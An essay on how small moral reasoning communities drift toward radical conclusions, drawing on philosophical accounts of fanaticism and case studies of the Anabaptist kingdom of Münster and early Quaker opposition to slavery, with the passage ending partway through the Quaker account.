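# Moral Reasoning Communities That Reached Radical Conclusions

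## What moral drift is and how it differs from moral discovery

Moral drift occurs when a group's moral conclusions move away from those of the society around it, more because of the group's situation than because of good reasons. In moral discovery, a group may move just as far, but it does so for good reasons. The two are hard to tell apart from inside the group, and often from outside too, at least at the time. Small groups that set out to work out what is right and live by it have produced both. Quakers came to condemn slavery while many of their neighbours accepted it, and a band of Japanese revolutionaries ended up purging its own members in the winter of 1971–72.

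Some of the people who try hardest to reason well about morality end up further from ordinary decency than people who have hardly thought about it, though one would expect practice to improve their reasoning. Bad motives explain only part of this. Justice Everywhere's *What is Moral Extremism and Why Should We Care About It?* grants that zealous evildoers use moral talk partly to hide uglier motives, but holds that much of it is sincere and that the ideals behind it are recognisably moral ones gone badly wrong.

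### Terms

A moral reasoning community is a group whose members meet or live together partly to work out what is right, and who expect each other to act on the result. A commune that debates private property on Sunday and collects everybody's savings on Monday is one. A university ethics seminar is not, since nobody there expects the others to go home and give anything away. Some of these communities are also high-demand groups, which claim most of their members' time, loyalty, money or private life: members might hand over their wages, say, and ask permission to visit their parents. (The everyday word is "cult", which tends to settle the verdict before anyone has looked at the facts.)

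An ordinary moral reaction is the sense, prior to any argument, that an act is wrong. Most people, for example, recoil at the idea of betraying a friend well before they could say why. Moral philosophers have tried to supplement such reactions with more systematic principles. Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best results, so a consequentialist will break a promise if breaking it does more good overall. A side constraint is a rule that nobody may break, even to get a better result. Someone who treats "do not kill" as a side constraint will not kill one person to save five.

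A group has drifted if, for example, it comes to approve of lying to outsiders because everyone who objected has left. Its average opinion has changed, but nobody in it has learned anything. This counts as drift because of how the opinion changed, regardless of whether the new opinion is right. A group could drift into a true view by luck, and careful reasoning can still lead a group to a false one.

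### The fanatic

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), R. M. Hare described a person whom the demand for consistency does not stop from harming others. His argument, as Cassam (2021) sets it out in *Fanaticism*, separates interests from ideals. To have an interest is, roughly, to want something or need it as a means, while to have an ideal is to think some kind of thing pre-eminently good. A familiar way to dissuade someone who would harm others is to ask him to imagine being in their place. Hare imagines a liberal asking a Nazi who wants all Jews killed to suppose he found out that he was a Jew. A man who merely pursued his own interests would give way, but the fanatic replies that in that case he too should die. Hare adds that such a man might even claim to be the better person because, unlike his opponent, he does not drop a principle once it starts to hurt him.

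Uncomfortably, the fanatic passes the test, because he has applied his rule to everybody, including himself. Cassam finds two conditions in Hare's portrait: a willingness to trample on others' interests and ideals, and a willingness to sacrifice one's own interests. He remarks that someone who meets only the first is a bully.

Cassam's own account has more conditions. His fanatic has "perverted" (morally objectionable) ideals and feels unwarranted contempt for everyone else's. He will not think critically about his ideals because he wrongly believes they are beyond doubt. He also treats all compromise as capitulation. Cassam borrows from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who calls a compromise "rotten" if it sets up or maintains an inhuman regime. Unlike a person of principle, who refuses rotten compromises, the fanatic thinks all compromises are rotten.

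Cassam thinks William Lloyd Garrison, the American abolitionist who demanded the immediate and unconditional end of slavery, was not a fanatic by these standards. He also thinks the radical abolitionists who proudly called themselves fanatics misdescribed themselves. Garrison was a pacifist who admitted he was unsure of his opinions on particular issues and invited discussion that might change his mind. He refused to moderate his demands partly because large demands draw larger concessions. Cassam calls him a radical, meaning someone who wants sweeping change soon and will go outside the usual channels to get it, but who can still doubt himself.

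In *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* (2019), Paul Katsafanas puts the fault elsewhere. He examines a case that a Boston medical journal published in 1880. Charles Freeman, a farmer and mail carrier in a Massachusetts village, had begun to receive what he took to be messages from God. His wife read him a paper about Abraham's sacrifice of Isaac. The following night he became convinced that God was testing him in the same way, and he stabbed his daughter to death. He expected her to rise by morning, and then on the third day. When the third day passed, he was untroubled because, he said, "day" in scripture had no fixed length.

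Katsafanas is struck by how narrow the defect in Freeman's reasoning is. Freeman would not examine his premise, but he reasoned quite well from it, and his point about the word was rather clever. Katsafanas sees the same pattern in the Islamic State group's rulings on the enslavement of captives, which are grotesque even though the group tried to make them consistent.

His explanation has four parts. The fanatic holds some value sacred and will not question it or trade it off against other values. He needs it to be sacred to keep his sense of self intact. He sees its status as threatened when other people do not accept it. And he identifies with a group that the value defines. None of these conditions depends on whether the value is good.

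That is the main objection to Cassam, and Katsafanas (2024), in *What's so bad about fanaticism?*, uses the case of John Brown to make it. In 1856 Brown and his sons dragged five supporters of slavery from their houses and hacked them to death with swords; three years later he led the raid on the federal armoury at Harpers Ferry. His cause was just, so on Cassam's account he cannot be a fanatic. Katsafanas objects that this follows only from how Cassam defines the word. English has no separate word for stubbornness towards good ends, and two people with the same psychology and the same conduct should not get different labels because one of them had the better cause. Hare himself had reached a similar view by 1981, when he wrote that one can be fanatical about moral opinions "even when they are sound ones". Cassam replies that the attitude cannot be separated from the ideal so easily, since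 nobody can be a Nazi and also oppose trampling on people.

Cassam and Katsafanas also disagree about closed-mindedness. Cassam thinks the refusal to think critically is part of what is wrong with fanatics. Katsafanas thinks a commitment that no argument would dislodge, and that its holder intends to keep that way, can be admirable. He calls this devotion, and says that parents and many campaigners against oppression have it. In his account, devotion becomes fanaticism when a person sees threats that do not exist and treats mere disagreement as an attack.

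For a group that reasons about morality, this second dispute is probably the more useful one. If Cassam is right, the thing to look for is whether members can still doubt. If Katsafanas is right, it is what happens to the member who disagrees, and an observer can check that without first deciding whether the group's ideal was a perverted one. Both accounts at least share a core: moral fanaticism is unconditional devotion to an ideal, held at any cost to oneself or others and closed to doubt. (Decision theorists use "fanaticism" for something else, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good beats a certain modest one.)

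### Following the argument, forwards and backwards

Unlike Freeman, who would not question his premise, some people question everything and accept whatever seems to follow, yet they can still reach terrible conclusions. Their ideal is old and respectable. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that we must go wherever the argument carries us, like a wind. Calhoun, in *"Follow the Argument" and Two Other Socratic Principles*, takes this to hold even when the conclusion is unpleasant or shocking. Philosophers admire this willingness to follow an argument but doubt that they have much of it. *On the Value of Changing Your Mind* quotes Martha Nussbaum's eulogy for Hilary Putnam, in which she complains that most philosophers talk about following the argument and then lapse into dogmatism.

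Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, proposes in *Following the Argument Where It Leads* (2011) that the injunction requires a kind of "modalized" reasonableness. "Modal" refers to how things would be in other circumstances. Roughly, someone who follows the injunction believes what is reasonable and would have believed something else if the reasons had supported it. On that reading, people do not have to accept an argument's conclusion just because they cannot immediately refute it.

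Kelly then weighs the ideal against a common-sense reply that philosophers name after G. E. Moore. Some things, in David Lewis's words, "we know better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument" against them. Zeno, for example, argued that motion is impossible. Doulas and Welchance give the usual response in *Against Philosophical Proofs Against Common Sense*, which is that it is much more certain that things move than that Zeno's premises are true. So the shocking conclusion is evidence that a premise is false, even if nobody can yet say which. In *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, McPherson considers the same reply in ethics, where it could be used against theories that openly attack common-sense morality, such as those of Derek Parfit and Shelly Kagan.

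A short syllogism shows how the move works.

1. The right act is always the one with the best results.
2. Killing this healthy patient and giving his organs to five dying ones would have the best results.
3. So killing him is right.

One reader accepts both premises and concludes that the killing is justified. Another is convinced that the killing is wrong, so she keeps the second premise and rejects the first, consequentialism. A third keeps consequentialism but rejects the second premise, on the ground that people would soon stop going to hospitals. All three inferences are valid. The only inconsistent position is to accept both premises and deny the conclusion.

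Someone who is 90% sure of each of the two premises must, to be consistent, be at least 80% sure of the conclusion. Someone who is 99% sure that the killing is wrong must be at least 99% sure that one of the premises is false. Nobody can consistently hold all of these confidences at once, so a person who has them should revise the ones that had weaker grounds to begin with. A group that has talked itself out of trusting its ordinary moral reactions can reason only from the premises to the conclusion, because it no longer counts the apparent wrongness of the killing as evidence against the premises.

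Rejecting a premise because the conclusion seems wrong is not always safe. If every person has a right to liberty and slaves are persons, then slavery is wrong. A comfortable slaveholder, certain that slavery was acceptable, could conclude instead that one of the premises was false. His certainty was no evidence for his view, though it may have felt to him much as ours does to us. Hare drew a strong conclusion from this general problem. According to the profile *Richard Hare*, he rejected reliance on moral intuitions even after philosophers had organized them into a system. Kelly is more sympathetic to common sense but concedes that science has overturned large parts of it. He adds that common sense is more vulnerable to science than to philosophy, because the special theory of relativity deserves more belief than even the most sophisticated philosophical system. Moral arguments do not have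 that kind of support. This seems a good reason to give ordinary reactions considerable weight, especially reactions against killing or betraying someone, but not to treat them as decisive.

### Telling the outcomes apart

A group that reaches a radical conclusion may be right, as the abolitionists were, or odd but harmless, or it may destroy people. The strangeness of a conclusion doesn't show which of these has happened, because it measures only the conclusion's distance from the observer's own society, which may itself be wrong. Cassam relates that when the abolitionist Stephen Foster stood up uninvited at a meeting in 1842 and began to lecture against slavery, his audience threw him down a flight of stairs. Kant thought that meditators who sat in dark rooms seeking the annihilation of the self were the most extreme fanatics of all, but Katsafanas replies that a Buddhist sage of this sort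 is peaceful and tolerant. The outcomes can also overlap, since Brown was right about slavery and also killed people outside their own homes.

The better questions are the same for every group. What were its premises, and which step in its reasoning failed? What pressures acted on its members? Like-minded people tend to grow more extreme as they talk, for example, and moderates who might have slowed the group down may leave. Who was harmed, and who was free to leave?

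Freeman's household was too small to count as a moral reasoning community, but it shows what we can learn by asking the questions. He believed that God spoke to him directly and that he must obey. His reasoning failed early, when he took a peculiar sensation for a divine command, and was fairly orderly after that. His wife tried to dissuade him before he killed his daughter, and accepted his explanation afterwards. He then showed the body to some twenty fellow Adventists and persuaded them too, so by the next day no one near him was contradicting him. His daughter was the only person in the story who had no say and no way out.

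### What a handful of cases cannot show

People remember notorious groups, but a commune that argued itself into an alarming doctrine, then dropped it and disbanded, has left little for historians to find. Cases can therefore show how drift happens, sometimes in great detail, but not how often. They also can't establish causes on their own. If every group on a list of disasters had a domineering leader, that would tell us little unless we also knew how common such leaders were in groups that came to no harm. Groups whose radical conclusions were later adopted by the wider society are also easy to overlook, because people now think of them as reformers and no longer find them strange.

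The record's second weakness is that the groups' enemies wrote much of it. The reformer Philip Melanchthon, a colleague of Luther's, said of the Anabaptists that their "fanatic ravings should be abominated". In 1836 John C. Calhoun told the United States Senate that the abolitionists were waging "a war of religious and political fanaticism". Critics thus made the same accusation against Christians who waited for new revelations and against people who wanted to end slavery. Some of the accused accepted the label. William Wilberforce, who led the British campaign against the slave trade, told the House of Commons in 1816 that if sympathy with suffering was fanaticism, he was an incurable fanatic. Members' own accounts are biased in the group's favor, and a prosecutor's charges against living people remain allegations until a court rules on them. An event probably happened if both a group's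 enemies and its members describe it, but a motive that only the enemies report deserves much less trust.

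## The Anabaptist kingdom of Münster, 1534–1535

In February 1534 Anabaptist reformers took control of Münster, a cathedral city in north-western Germany. Anabaptists were radical Protestants who baptized only people old enough to profess a belief. The reformers had started out arguing about the sacraments, but within a year of taking the city their leader was calling himself a king and personally beheading people. By the time the bishop's army recaptured Münster in June 1535, they had pooled their property, made polygamy the rule and announced that God's people must take up the sword against the godless.

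Their theologian, Bernhard Rothmann, defended these changes in print, so historians can follow the group's reasoning in its own words. For the events themselves, they depend mostly on accounts by the group's enemies. Hermann von Kerssenbrock, who was at the cathedral school when the movement began, later wrote a long Latin history of the Anabaptists' "madness". According to GAMEO's *Rothmann, Bernhard (ca. 1495- ca. 1535)* (1958), an article in an online Mennonite encyclopedia, Kerssenbrock would not give the contents of Rothmann's writings in German for fear of spreading the ideas. Heinrich Gresbeck, a carpenter, wrote the only eyewitness account from inside the city. He also showed the bishop's troops the way in, and because he had lived under the regime for over a year, he had some reason to blacken it. *Die Entstehung der täuferischen Schreckensherrschaft von Münster* (2017) ranks his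 report as the weightiest testimony from the Catholic side, but highly tendentious.

Sympathetic historians are also biased. Brown (2021) observes that theologians writing about early Anabaptism have tended to play down its belief that the world was about to end, because they want to separate its tradition of peace from Münster.

### Rothmann's argument

By the end of 1534 Rothmann's position came to roughly this:

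1. Only what scripture commands binds a Christian.
2. Scripture shows the baptism of believers and no other kind.
3. A church of the baptized must keep apart from the ungodly.
4. The first Christians held their goods in common, and the restored church should too.
5. The patriarchs had several wives, so a Christian man may.
6. The time has come for God's people to use the sword.

Bernhard Rothmann brought the Reformation into Münster as a preacher with Lutheran friends, and in September 1532 he was still sharply criticising the Anabaptists in a letter. Over the next year he changed his mind about infant baptism. The *Confession of the Two Sacraments*, which he published with five other preachers in November 1533, defines baptism as a dipping in water that the candidate "desires and receives as a true sign that he has died to sin". An infant cannot desire it and has no sinful life to leave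 behind, so by this definition infant baptism is not baptism.

His opponents had trouble answering him. In August 1533 the city council had a distinguished humanist debate him, then stopped the debate after two days, ostensibly because the old man was tired. The Strasbourg reformer Martin Bucer wrote to him that infant baptism must stay for the sake of the church's unity. This didn't address his question, which was what scripture commanded, and GAMEO reports that the letter turned him further against infant baptism.

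Other circumstances also influenced Rothmann. The guilds backed him against the city's ruling families and the bishop, the Lutherans were pressing him to revise his church order, and he wanted the support of the Anabaptists arriving from the Netherlands. Still, he argued against infant baptism before he acted on the argument. On 5 January 1534, he and several of his colleagues were baptized by two emissaries of Jan Matthys, a baker from Haarlem whose followers believed he was a prophet.

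### From the election to the siege

On 23 January the bishop, Franz von Waldeck, ordered the imprisonment of all Anabaptists. On 9 February they seized the city hall, and on 23 February they gained legal control of the council. Bernhard Knipperdolling, a cloth merchant, became mayor. *The Common Man and the Rise of the Anabaptist Kingdom of Münster* argues that ordinary citizens deliberately put the Anabaptists in power, and that the usual story of a few leaders using coercion or tricks is wrong.

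Four days after taking the council, the new rulers expelled everyone who refused baptism. Rothmann held that the church must keep apart. A congregation could do this by choosing its own members, but once the congregation was a whole city, keeping apart meant driving people from their homes. The people most likely to object were now gone (an early case of selective exit), and believers from the Netherlands took their place.

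The bishop laid siege to the city. At Easter, Matthys felt inspired to scatter the besiegers with a handful of men, as in ancient Israel. He led them outside the walls and died there. His disciple Jan van Leiden, a former tailor's apprentice of about twenty-five, took over and soon replaced the council with twelve elders, one for each tribe of Israel.

Jan introduced polygamy that summer, although Rothmann and other preachers objected. Heinrich Mollenhecke then led a revolt, which the regime put down brutally. After the defenders repelled a major assault on 31 August, another prophet proclaimed Jan king of the New Zion, and he held court from a throne in the market square. The city held out until 25 June 1535, when Gresbeck led a party of the bishop's soldiers through a gate. The victors killed most of the men. They tortured Jan, Knipperdolling and a third leader to death the following January.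 GAMEO's *Münster Anabaptists* (1957) notes that the cages that held their corpses still hang from the tower of St. Lambert's church.

The number of people the regime executed is uncertain. Suderman (2017), in *Sometimes It's the Place*, cites confessions in which Jan admitted to killing forty-eight people himself and Knipperdolling to beheading twelve or thirteen. The confessions may be unreliable because both men were the bishop's prisoners, but they are consistent with the city's own laws, which prescribed death for cursing God or the government, for adultery and for disobeying one's parents. Suderman adds that the Münsterites defended themselves by pointing out that their neighbours used the same sorts of violence, and governments elsewhere did regularly execute Anabaptists for their beliefs. He interprets the kingdom as deliberate "social theatre" that reflected the cruelty around it.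 This explains the renamed streets and the throne better than the beheadings, and he concedes that the regime widened the list of capital crimes and curtailed trials.

### Did the argument lead or follow?

Rothmann published his main defence of the new order, the *Restitution*, in October 1534, after the city had adopted most of what he was defending. *On Vengeance* followed in December.

| Conclusion | Rothmann's case for it | Practice in Münster |
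|---|---|---|
| Baptize believers only | *Confession*, November 1533 | January 1534 |
| Keep apart from the ungodly | During 1533, as he broke with the Lutherans | Expulsions, 27 February 1534 |
| Hold goods in common | *Restitution*, October 1534 | Spring 1534 or soon after |
| A man may have several wives | *Restitution*, October 1534 | Summer 1534 |
| God's people may use the sword | *Restitution*, then *On Vengeance*, December 1534 | Seizure of the city hall, February 1534, then the siege |
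| Jan is the promised David | *On Vengeance*, December 1534 | Kingship, from about September 1534 |

Rothmann may have preached his views well before they appeared in print, so the table may date them too late. On property, though, he wrote in the *Restitution* that buying, selling and working for money had already ended.

Polygamy is the clearest case of argument following practice, since Rothmann had opposed it before he defended it. He argued that the patriarchs had several wives and that God had never forbidden it. He also complained that too many wives were leading their husbands about like bears. His argument from scripture shows at best that polygamy is allowed. But the regime turned a convent into a prison for women who refused to marry, and by Rothmann's own first principle, nobody should have been forced to do something just because scripture did not forbid it. He had also switched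 the burden of proof. He rejected infant baptism because he could not find it in scripture, but for polygamy he required only that scripture not prohibit it.

The siege and the shortage of men offer a more practical explanation for the polygamy. Many men had fled in February and left their wives behind, and others died in the fighting. GAMEO treats polygamy as partly a welfare measure that would attach each woman to a household. This is plausible as a partial explanation, but it doesn't account for the prison, and a household can take in a woman without anyone marrying her. Kerssenbrock and the other hostile writers blamed lust, and said Jan had about fifteen wives and Rothmann nine. Only enemies report that motive, whereas Rothmann openly defended the polygamy.

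The siege explains more of the violence. A surrounded city has good reason to fear traitors, and Münster eventually fell to one. The siege explains less well the death penalty for adulterers and disobedient children, which the Münsterites took from Leviticus and Exodus. Nor did it create the belief that the "children of Jacob" would help God destroy the "children of Esau", which GAMEO dates to before the siege. In the *Restitution*, Rothmann insisted that the Old Testament was by no means out of date, and once people accepted ancient Israel as a pattern to copy, a leader could use it to justify a great many things. A woman named Hille Feicken set out to kill the bishop because Judith had killed Holofernes. The besiegers caught and executed her.

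Scholars disagree about how far Rothmann believed his own arguments. According to the original GAMEO article, he adopted other men's radical ideas after examining them conscientiously. In a 1989 update, Gary Waite writes that on polygamy Rothmann "had little choice but to acquiesce and to rationalize". The order of events fits both accounts, because a man who has to defend a position every week may well come to believe it. Either way, Rothmann had felt that polygamy was wrong, and he came to treat that feeling as a mistake when he could have treated it as evidence against his reading of the patriarchs.

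### Why the failed prophecies did not end it

The movement survived two clear failures of prophecy. Melchior Hoffman, the preacher from whom most of the Dutch Anabaptists took their beliefs, had expected Christ to return in 1533 and establish the New Jerusalem in Strasbourg. When the year ended without Christ's return and with Hoffman in a Strasbourg prison, his followers changed the place to Münster and the date to 1535. The second failure came when Matthys rode out of Münster to his death, after which the city followed another prophet.

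The best-known explanation of why believers persist after a failed prophecy comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and some paid observers had joined a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucer. They theorized that people who have staked a lot on a belief, and have fellow believers to support them, will not give it up when events refute it. Instead, they will explain the failure away and then try to convert others, because each convert reassures them. *When Prophecy Fails* reports that the group did this. After no saucer came, it says, Martin received a message that the group's goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood, and members who had shunned publicity began telephoning the press. The case became a founding example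 of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

Münster seems to fit this pattern. After Matthys's death, Jan van Leiden sent out twenty-seven apostles, most of whom the authorities killed, and another agent carried *On Vengeance* around the Netherlands to find recruits. But the Anabaptists had already been recruiting hard before Matthys died, and a besieged city has an obvious reason to want more men.

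The original study is now in doubt as well. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), the independent scholar Thomas Kelly (not the Princeton philosopher) used newly unsealed archives to argue that the study's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. By his account, Martin's group had sought converts well before December, and afterwards Martin recanted and the group dissolved. He also found that the researchers had fabricated psychic messages, and that Riecken, who posed as a spiritual authority, later admitted he had "precipitated" the climax. Kelly points out that later researchers mostly failed to find the predicted burst of preaching in other groups, including a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses.

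Others, including J. Gordon Melton, defend the wider claim that religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy. In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, Melton argues that they do so by deciding that the prophecy came true in some invisible sense and by renewing their commitment to each other. Kelly replies that scholars notice the groups that survive, and that two of Melton's five examples broke up at once. *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025) quotes a report from the news site The Debrief that not everybody thinks Kelly has overturned the older research.

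Explaining Münster may not require a special psychological mechanism. Martin's disappointed followers could go home, but in Münster the doubters had already left or faced execution, an army stood outside, and the law forbade the baptized to talk with strangers. Some who kept up the observances may have stopped believing long before June 1535. Friedrich Brune, a historian cited by GAMEO, thinks many followers never shared the leaders' radical views and afterwards returned to a more ordinary Protestantism. Other sects have outlasted their prophecies by changing course, as the Quakers did when they turned from prophecy to discipline.

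### Menno Simons

Menno Simons, a Dutch priest who left the Catholic church at about the time Münster fell, is close to a historical control. He came from the same movement, the followers of Hoffman, and shared most of Rothmann's premises: the authority of scripture, the baptism of believers, a church apart from the world, and the expectation that God would soon punish "Babylon". In 1535 he wrote a *Testimony Against John van Leyden*.

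Much of the tract concerns Jan's claim to be the David whom the prophets had promised. Menno replies that the promised David is Christ, so any other man who takes the title blasphemes. His argument about the sword rests on the rule that physical figures in the Old Testament point to spiritual things to come, not to other physical things. David's sword therefore stands for the word of God, which Menno says is the only sword a Christian may carry.

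Rothmann disagreed with Menno, maintaining that the kingdom in Münster was physical and rejecting spiritual readings of it as obstacles to the truth. His view implied that Christians should repeat the wars and kingship of Israel and the marriages of the patriarchs, while Menno's implied that Christ had already fulfilled these in another form and nobody should act them out again.

Menno also answered the strongest argument for the sword, that God meant to destroy Babylon and needed Christians as his instruments. He agreed that God would destroy it, "but not by his christians", and pointed out that in Jeremiah God uses the Medes, who were heathens. He also argued that the apostle James tells believers to be patient until the Lord comes, and since the Lord had not come, they could not yet fight. Menno in effect treated the ban on killing as a side constraint, which Christians had to obey even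 when God wanted the outcome that killing would serve.

The comparison is imperfect, because Menno had no city to defend and wrote when the kingdom was already in trouble. But he did spend much of his life moving from place to place to escape persecution. Brown counts him and Clemens Adler as Anabaptists whose belief that the end was near led them towards nonresistance. So neither that belief nor persecution was enough to make an Anabaptist violent. The Mennonites, who take their name from Menno, still hold to his pacifism.

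In 1542 another group of peaceful Anabaptists, the brotherhood around Pilgram Marpeck, published a revised translation of Rothmann's *Confession*. According to GAMEO, they kept its rebuttal of the arguments for infant baptism but put more stress on the difference between the Old Testament and the New, and deliberately added passages against the use of force.

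## The Quakers and slavery, 1657–1776

In September 1776 the Quakers of Pennsylvania and New Jersey told their local congregations to expel members who refused to free their slaves. Eighty-eight years earlier, four Quakers from Germantown, near Philadelphia, had asked fellow Quakers to condemn slavery. The Quakers, or Society of Friends, began in England around 1650 as a radical Protestant movement. Like Menno Simons they refused to fight, and like the prophets of Münster they believed God still spoke directly to individuals. Some of them concluded that no one may own another person, a view nearly everyone now accepts.

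Early Quaker opposition to slavery looked eccentric at the time, even to other Quakers. Frost notes in *George Fox's Ambiguous Anti-slavery Legacy* that William Penn, the Quaker who founded Pennsylvania, bought and sold slaves. According to Soderlund's *Quakers and Slavery* (1985), most of the men who led the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, the region's governing Quaker assembly, in the 1730s were wealthy, and many owned slaves.

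### From an inner light to freedom

Quakers held that Christ taught every person inwardly. In 1657 George Fox, the movement's principal founder, wrote to Quakers overseas who had "Blacks and Indian slaves". He told them that God had made all nations of one blood, that Christ enlightens everyone who comes into the world, and that the gospel brings liberty to every captive creature, but he did not tell them to free their slaves.

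Fox went further when he visited Barbados in 1671. He urged masters to teach their slaves, treat them gently and free them after a long term of service, thirty years in one version. But Frost finds no sign that he ever questioned slavery itself. Fox was used to separating spiritual freedom from physical freedom, and he blamed social evils on individual sinners. He was also staying with a Quaker relative by marriage who owned about a hundred slaves.

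Belief in an inner light does not by itself rule out owning people. Friends who disliked abolition argued that equality before God meant only that anyone could receive the Light. According to Soderlund, abolitionists added the premise that a master can force a slave to do the master's will instead of God's. An owner who sold a husband away from his wife, for example, practically forced both into adultery. Quaker pacifism supplied a second argument, since slave traders captured Africans by violence and masters needed at least the threat of violence to keep them enslaved.

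William Edmundson, who had travelled with Fox, went further than him on returning to Barbados in 1675. He asked slaveholding Friends to "make their conditions your own" and called perpetual slavery unlawful. George Gray, a Quaker minister with a plantation on the island, started from the same scriptures as Fox but reached the opposite conclusion from Edmundson. He wrote that freeing slaves "in our own Will and Time" might bring them into a worse bondage to sin. His argument holds up fairly well if only the soul's freedom matters. It also served his own interests, since he owned slaves and divided them among his three sons in his will.

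### The Germantown protest

The four Germantown men relied on a plainer argument. The National Park Service's *Germantown Friends' First Protest Against Slavery, 1688* transcribes their petition of April 1688, which begins with passengers who see a strange ship and are terrified that Turks will seize and sell them. The petitioners asked how Christians who buy Africans are any better. They argued that we should do to others as we would have them do to us, whatever their descent or colour, and that people who buy stolen men are no better than the thieves. They also worried that slavery was giving Pennsylvania a bad name in Europe. Although they were pacifists, they asked whether the slaves did not have as much right to fight for their freedom as the masters had to keep them enslaved.

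This argument does not require a belief in the inner light. Hare's liberal makes the same appeal to the Nazi, but Hare's fanatic has an answer, and the slaveholding Quakers gave none. The monthly meeting found the matter "so weighty" that it was not expedient to meddle with it, and sent it to the quarterly meeting, which also found it too weighty. In a minute quoted in Mueller's *Early Protests*, the Yearly Meeting declined to give "a positive judgment" because the question concerned Friends in so many other places.

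The petition then disappeared. In 1843 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting's official history, *Brief Statement of the Rise and Progress of the Testimony*, reported that searchers had looked for it several times and feared it was lost. The petition turned up the following year. The reformers' heirs wrote the *Brief Statement*, so its bias is the opposite of that in the chronicles of Münster. It presents Fox as someone who saw the sin of slaveholding "in its true light", but his writings hardly support this.

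### Nayler and the sense of the meeting

Friends had a reason to distrust members who claimed new revelations. In October 1656 James Nayler, then as prominent a preacher as Fox, rode into Bristol in imitation of Christ's entry into Jerusalem, while his followers sang "Holy, holy, holy" before him. Nayler said his ride was a sign of the Christ within everyone. Parliament convicted him of blasphemy and had him whipped, branded on the forehead, bored through the tongue with a hot iron and imprisoned. *George Fox as Enthusiast* (1989) observes that the belief in an inward teacher easily led to the view that Christ was within each individual.

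The scandal helped persuade Fox and others to make individual inspiration answerable to the group. Persecution also gave them reason to organise and to watch what members published. They built up a hierarchy of meetings. Preparative meetings readied business for the monthly meetings, which carried out policy and disciplined members. Quarterly meetings supervised the monthly ones, and a yearly meeting made the rules. The clerk took no votes, but waited until those present had reached the "sense of the meeting", a general agreement that they took to reflect God's will, and then recorded it as a minute. Often the minute was only an "advice", with no penalty for ignoring it.

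A proposal could therefore stall at any level, and a determined minority could hold it up for years. Authors also needed permission from the overseers of the press, who according to Soderlund blocked every antislavery paper until 1753. A member who published without permission could expect to be disowned, or expelled. Frost found that the three overseers of 1700 were all rich and active in politics, and that at least one owned slaves. In 1701 they reprinted Fox's Barbados sermon. Frost suggests, though he admits he cannot prove it, that they chose it because it offered abolitionists a hint of eventual freedom without condemning slaveholders, and carried the most respected name in the movement. He says the Yearly Meeting's minutes do not mention slavery for the next eleven years, but the official history quotes a minute on slavery from 1711.

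The monthly meeting at Chester, south-west of Philadelphia, kept asking for more. The minutes record a very slow retreat.

| Year | Request | The Yearly Meeting's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | Germantown asks whether Christians may keep slaves | No judgment |
| 1696 | Several members submit papers against slavery | Friends should not encourage imports, and should bring their slaves to worship |
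| 1711 | Chester objects to buying and importing | Merchants should ask their correspondents to send no more slaves |
| 1715 | Chester wants Friends to stop importing | Meetings should advise importers to stop, and nobody should judge another for keeping slaves |
| 1716 | Chester wants Friends to stop buying imported slaves | Friends should avoid it where they can, but "this is only caution and not censure" |
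| 1730 | Chester repeats the request | Friends should be "very cautious" about buying, and local meetings should admonish those who do |

The instruction of 1715 put opponents of slavery in an awkward position, which William Burling, a Quaker on Long Island, described in an address to the elders in 1718. So many Friends owned slaves that nobody could call the practice a sin without condemning his brethren, but a Friend whom God had told to speak had to either judge them or "quench the Spirit". Burling thought the church could not settle the matter without dangerous strife.

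### Benjamin Lay

Burling's address survives in *All Slave-Keepers That keep the Innocent in Bondage, Apostates*, a furious 1737 book by Benjamin Lay, who lacked Burling's patience. Lay was a hunchbacked Englishman, not much over four feet tall, who had seen slavery in Barbados before he moved to Philadelphia around 1731. He interrupts the address with his own comments. Where Burling calls slavery none of the least of the world's corruptions, Lay adds that it is the greatest. His best argument appealed to the Quakers' own pacifism. Friends refused to bear arms or to pay those who did, but they bought the captives of African wars, which Lay called purchasing the plunder.

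Lay published without asking the overseers' permission. He stood with one bare foot in the snow, and when people warned that he would make himself ill, he asked why they did not feel the same concern for the half-clothed slaves in their fields. He once kidnapped a Quaker child so that the parents would know what African parents suffered. On 19 September 1738 (the date HistoryNet gives), he came to the Yearly Meeting at Burlington with a soldier's uniform and a sword under his plain coat. He threw off the coat as he told the slaveholders that they might as well do the same with theirs, then drew the sword and ran it through a hollowed-out book. A bladder of red pokeberry juice inside the book burst over the Friends sitting nearby. They threw him out, and Swarthmore College's *Fearless and Fiery* says he lay on the doorstep for the rest of the day, so they had to step over him to leave.

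The Yearly Meeting had its clerk advertise in the newspapers that it took no responsibility for Lay or his book. Accounts of his disownment conflict. Kaharas, in *Benjamin Lay*, attributes it to the Yearly Meeting in 1738, while HistoryNet names the monthly meeting at Abington. Soderlund thinks he was hardly a member, because his meeting in England had disowned him years before. Lay complained that Friends had repeatedly had him carried out of meetings without first using any "gospel order", the steps they were supposed to take with an offender.

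### Woolman and the decisions of 1758 and 1776

John Woolman opposed slavery while keeping to the Quakers' rules. In 1742 his employer in New Jersey asked him to write a bill of sale for a black woman. He felt uneasy but wrote it, and told both his employer and the buyer that he thought keeping slaves was inconsistent with Christianity. Woolman treated his unease as evidence, unlike Rothmann, who had argued himself out of his unease about polygamy. He wrote an essay based largely on the golden rule, held it for some years, and then took it to the overseers of the press, who let him publish it in 1754. That year the Yearly Meeting sent its members an epistle against slavery that made much the same argument.

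Woolman never attacked other Friends in public. When he stayed with slaveholders in the South in 1757, he left silver for the slaves who had served him, to avoid profiting from their unpaid work. At the Yearly Meeting of 1758, some Friends wanted to do nothing and hope that God would open a way in time. Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* reports that Woolman stood up and said that the cries of the slaves had reached God and that "it is not a time for delay". By Woolman's own account, several slaveholders had asked for a rule against buying more slaves.

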